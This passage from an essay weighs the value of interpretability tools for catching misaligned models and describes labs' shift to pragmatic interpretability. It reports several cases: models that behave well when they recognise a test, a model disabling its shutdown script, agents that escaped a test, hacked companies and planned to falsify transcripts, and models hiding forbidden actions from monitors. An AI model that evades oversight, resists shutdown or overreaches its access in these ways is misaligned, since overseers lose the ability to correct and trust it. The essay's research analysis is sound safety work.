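|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

A company that knew alignment was easy would do better to ignore the tool and deploy, because false alarms reduce its payoff by about 0.04. If it knew alignment was hard, it would do better to halt, because the tool misses 30% of bad models. The tool would therefore fail a strict test of robustness, which requires it to help in every scenario. It is still worth having because nobody knows which scenario is real.

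The hard scenario also matters much more here than on the logistic curve. For a company that would otherwise deploy, that scenario accounts for about two-thirds of the tool's gain. A warning can replace an almost certain failure with a halt worth 0.6, whereas better techniques can do little to raise a 1% chance of success. The contrast with steady research is greatest if the easy and hard scenarios are equally likely, with no intermediate one. On the logistic curve, steady research then achieves almost nothing, but the tool is worth exactly as much as before.

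With these error rates, the tool is worth using only if the chance that the model is aligned is between 33% and 91%. Outside that range, the company should make the same decision whatever the tool shows. A confident optimist and a confident pessimist could therefore both reasonably decline to pay for it, given what they believe.

The weakest assumption is that the tool catches 70% of bad models in every scenario. Alignment may be hard because capable models hide their aims well, in which case the tool would work worst where the company most needs it. If it caught only 20% of bad models in the hard scenario, acting on its results would be worth 0.601 on average, almost the same as always halting. The broad case for interpretability depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody can measure without a capable model that is known to be deceptive.

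### Whether anyone would heed it

A company that ignores the warnings gets 0.5 with or without the tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that the managers of an AI project would ignore them. He also argued in *AGI Ruin* that one developer's refusal to run a dangerous system would not save anyone if a competitor built its own two years later. In the example, such competition lowers the value of halting. If that value falls below 0.125, even a company that believes the warning has no reason to stop.

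The tool can also do harm at a cautious company. Suppose a company that would otherwise have halted deploys every model the tool clears and overrides some of the warnings. If it overrides more than about 47% of them, its average result is worse than it would have been without the tool.

There is little evidence so far from real releases. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the best-known case, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved as well as it could when it recognised one.

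Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a simple way to reduce this, which Neel Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team took the difference in activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

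Interpretability therefore showed that an all-clear was false, which is very close to what Anthropic had wanted from it in 2023. Anthropic still released the model, but this doesn't clearly prove that managers ignore warnings. Google DeepMind considers current alignment tests highly contrived, and 8% on such a test could be tolerable for a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. The subtracted numbers might also themselves have encoded some tendency to misbehave, although Google DeepMind doubts it.

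A newer method gave a similar result. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, and Anthropic also released this model.

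In both cases interpretability changed what the company knew, and the release went ahead. An outsider can't tell whether managers overrode a warning or reasonably judged it too weak to act on. A company could make this much clearer by stating before an audit what kind of internal finding would stop a release.

Sometimes there is no warning because nobody has turned the monitor on. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its usual monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page investigation by the evaluation organisation METR and found no mention of interpretability or activations. OpenAI's own report did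 not mention them either, so as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals.

The investigators relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts, which the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skillful attempts that it missed. This is a good argument for reading internals, since editing a transcript does not change what the agent computed. But the model was a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the episode is weak evidence about release decisions. Interpretability tools also cannot affect the company's decision if nobody runs them or everybody ignores the results. Henry concedes that tools for studying such long, complex episodes are at an early stage.

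### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that over the previous year it had shifted to an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable task on current models as a proxy for that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

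One reason the team gave was that models had become more interesting to study, because they now recognised tests and sometimes seemed to scheme, which earlier models did not. The other was that progress on complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. Most existing methods worked poorly on large models that act over many steps and reason at length. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

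Sparse autoencoders were the main disappointment. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people can understand. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and got them to reproduce the original activations more accurately on standard measures. Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year, because nobody knew what a better score would let them do.

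The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods worked better. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team gave them lower priority because their uses did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

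In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without looking at its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The team now counts such work as interpretability, which it defines as anything that explains a model's behaviour or makes use of its internals. A definition that wide makes it easier to claim that interpretability is useful everywhere, but it also makes the claim less clear.

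In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security flaw in important code, for example, researchers would try to find out whether it was scheming or merely confused, rather than try to prove that the model is safe in general. DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that this leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving people, which is the gap Anthropic wanted to fill in 2023.

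Suppose, in the invented example, that a tool wrongly flags only 1% of good models but catches just 30% of bad ones. About 97% of the models it flags are bad, which could persuade a board or a government to halt deployment. Deploying only the models it clears is worth 0.588, which is 0.088 better than always deploying. But a cleared model still has a 41% chance of being bad, so a cautious company should halt even when the tool finds nothing.

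The new approach is mostly suited to intermediate scenarios, where models make mistakes that people can catch, study and correct. The team expects that if dangerous AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models, so lessons from today's models should carry over. The approach would help less if alignment is hard because models hide their aims well. For instance, future models may reason in numbers instead of words. The team thinks detecting deception in such models is extremely important, but that researchers know too little about them to study the problem productively yet.

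Google DeepMind claims that even pessimists who want a pause would benefit from rigorous evidence about a model caught misbehaving, because it would help others respond properly. That is plausible, but such evidence helps only if the model makes a visible mistake before it can do serious damage, and if somebody acts on the evidence.

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that much of the field had become "marginalist" and no longer aspired to solve alignment. The critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that having to show results within ten years would have hampered them. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce the risk a lot without solving the whole problem. Another commenter, who had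 left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems, said the disappointment was entirely foreseeable.

The team agrees with the critics that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but thinks too many people already choose it because they enjoy it. This would be a good answer if such research were as crowded as the team suspects, but the team admits that this is hard to judge for complete reverse engineering.

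### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's team made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that, as Pachocki also reported, reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to read activations instead.

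Another reason to study interpretability is to investigate recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what influenced its decision. Lindsey says the team has invested significantly in these investigations and in explaining the causes to the public.

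The results also favoured the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the model writing the explanations can invent thoughts that were never there. The essay argues more generally that once researchers must beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that scores well survives, even though it may not lead to understanding.

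Like Google DeepMind's change, this one mainly favours intermediate scenarios, where faults appear in time for developers to trace and remove them. But the monitors target misalignment that a model does not put into words, so they could matter in harder scenarios too. How much they matter there depends on whether a tool tested on today's models would still catch misalignment in a much more capable one, which was the weakest assumption in the example. The team also still pursues deeper understanding through basic research on how models think and generalise.

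The value of interpretability, like that of other slow research, also depends on how much time is left before AI becomes dangerous. If that takes twenty years, a team that plans only 18 months ahead may pass over the work that would have mattered most.

### What drove the decisions

Tractability was the main reason for both decisions. Both teams found complete understanding harder to achieve than they had hoped, while less demanding and less complete methods were already producing results. Neither team concluded that complete understanding would be useless or would help in too few scenarios.

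In the example, whose figures are rough, a perfect tool would be worth 0.20 for a company that would otherwise halt, and the ordinary one 0.09. The perfect tool is therefore the better one to pursue only if it is at least 45% as likely as the ordinary one to arrive in time. For a company that would otherwise deploy, the threshold is 63%. A perfect tool could be more useful than the ordinary one in every scenario and still be the worse choice. People who say that an agenda would help everywhere often mean that it would if it succeeded, and its chance of success can matter more than the number of scenarios in which it would help.

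Marginal value also mattered a lot, especially at Google DeepMind. The team said that one more interpretability researcher would probably achieve more through practical work on current models, which it called the most neglected and tractable part of the field. It gave particular weight to scenarios in which AI arrives within two to five years, because it thought those were the most important to influence. Lindsey doesn't use the term "marginal value", but a growing need for monitors and investigations is a reason to think that extra work on them achieves more now than it used to.

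Robustness had a smaller role. Google DeepMind advises researchers who are exploring to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks promising from several points of view and doesn't depend on a single explanation of how the work will help. Examples include models that reason at length and real cases of worrying behaviour. Tiny or artificial models are excluded because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. But this advice is for choosing what to study after deciding to do interpretability, and it concerns different routes to a good outcome, not different levels of difficulty.

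Google DeepMind comes closest to the usual argument for robustness when it defends applied work that makes current models safer. It expects that if many of its present beliefs are wrong, a group that simply kept doing such work will still have done some valuable things by the time very capable AI arrives. It calls this work a "diversifying bet", so even here the breadth comes from the research portfolio as a whole rather than from one kind of work.

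A funder can't use either decision to judge whether to support interpretability over other agendas. Google DeepMind's team asked how people with its skills could do the most good, and Nanda describes filtering projects by what interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to do. That is the right question for a team that already exists. A funder deciding whom to hire can't assume those skills, and should compare interpretability with what the same money could achieve in scalable oversight or theory.

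Advice about where additional researchers should work can also go out of date. In 2025, Google DeepMind urged more researchers to take up practical work because too few were doing it, and said that complete reverse engineering should remain one bet among several. A year later, Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction. If enough others follow, too few researchers will be trying to tell an aligned model from one that is pretending to be aligned. Some should then return to that work, by the same argument that persuaded both teams to change course.
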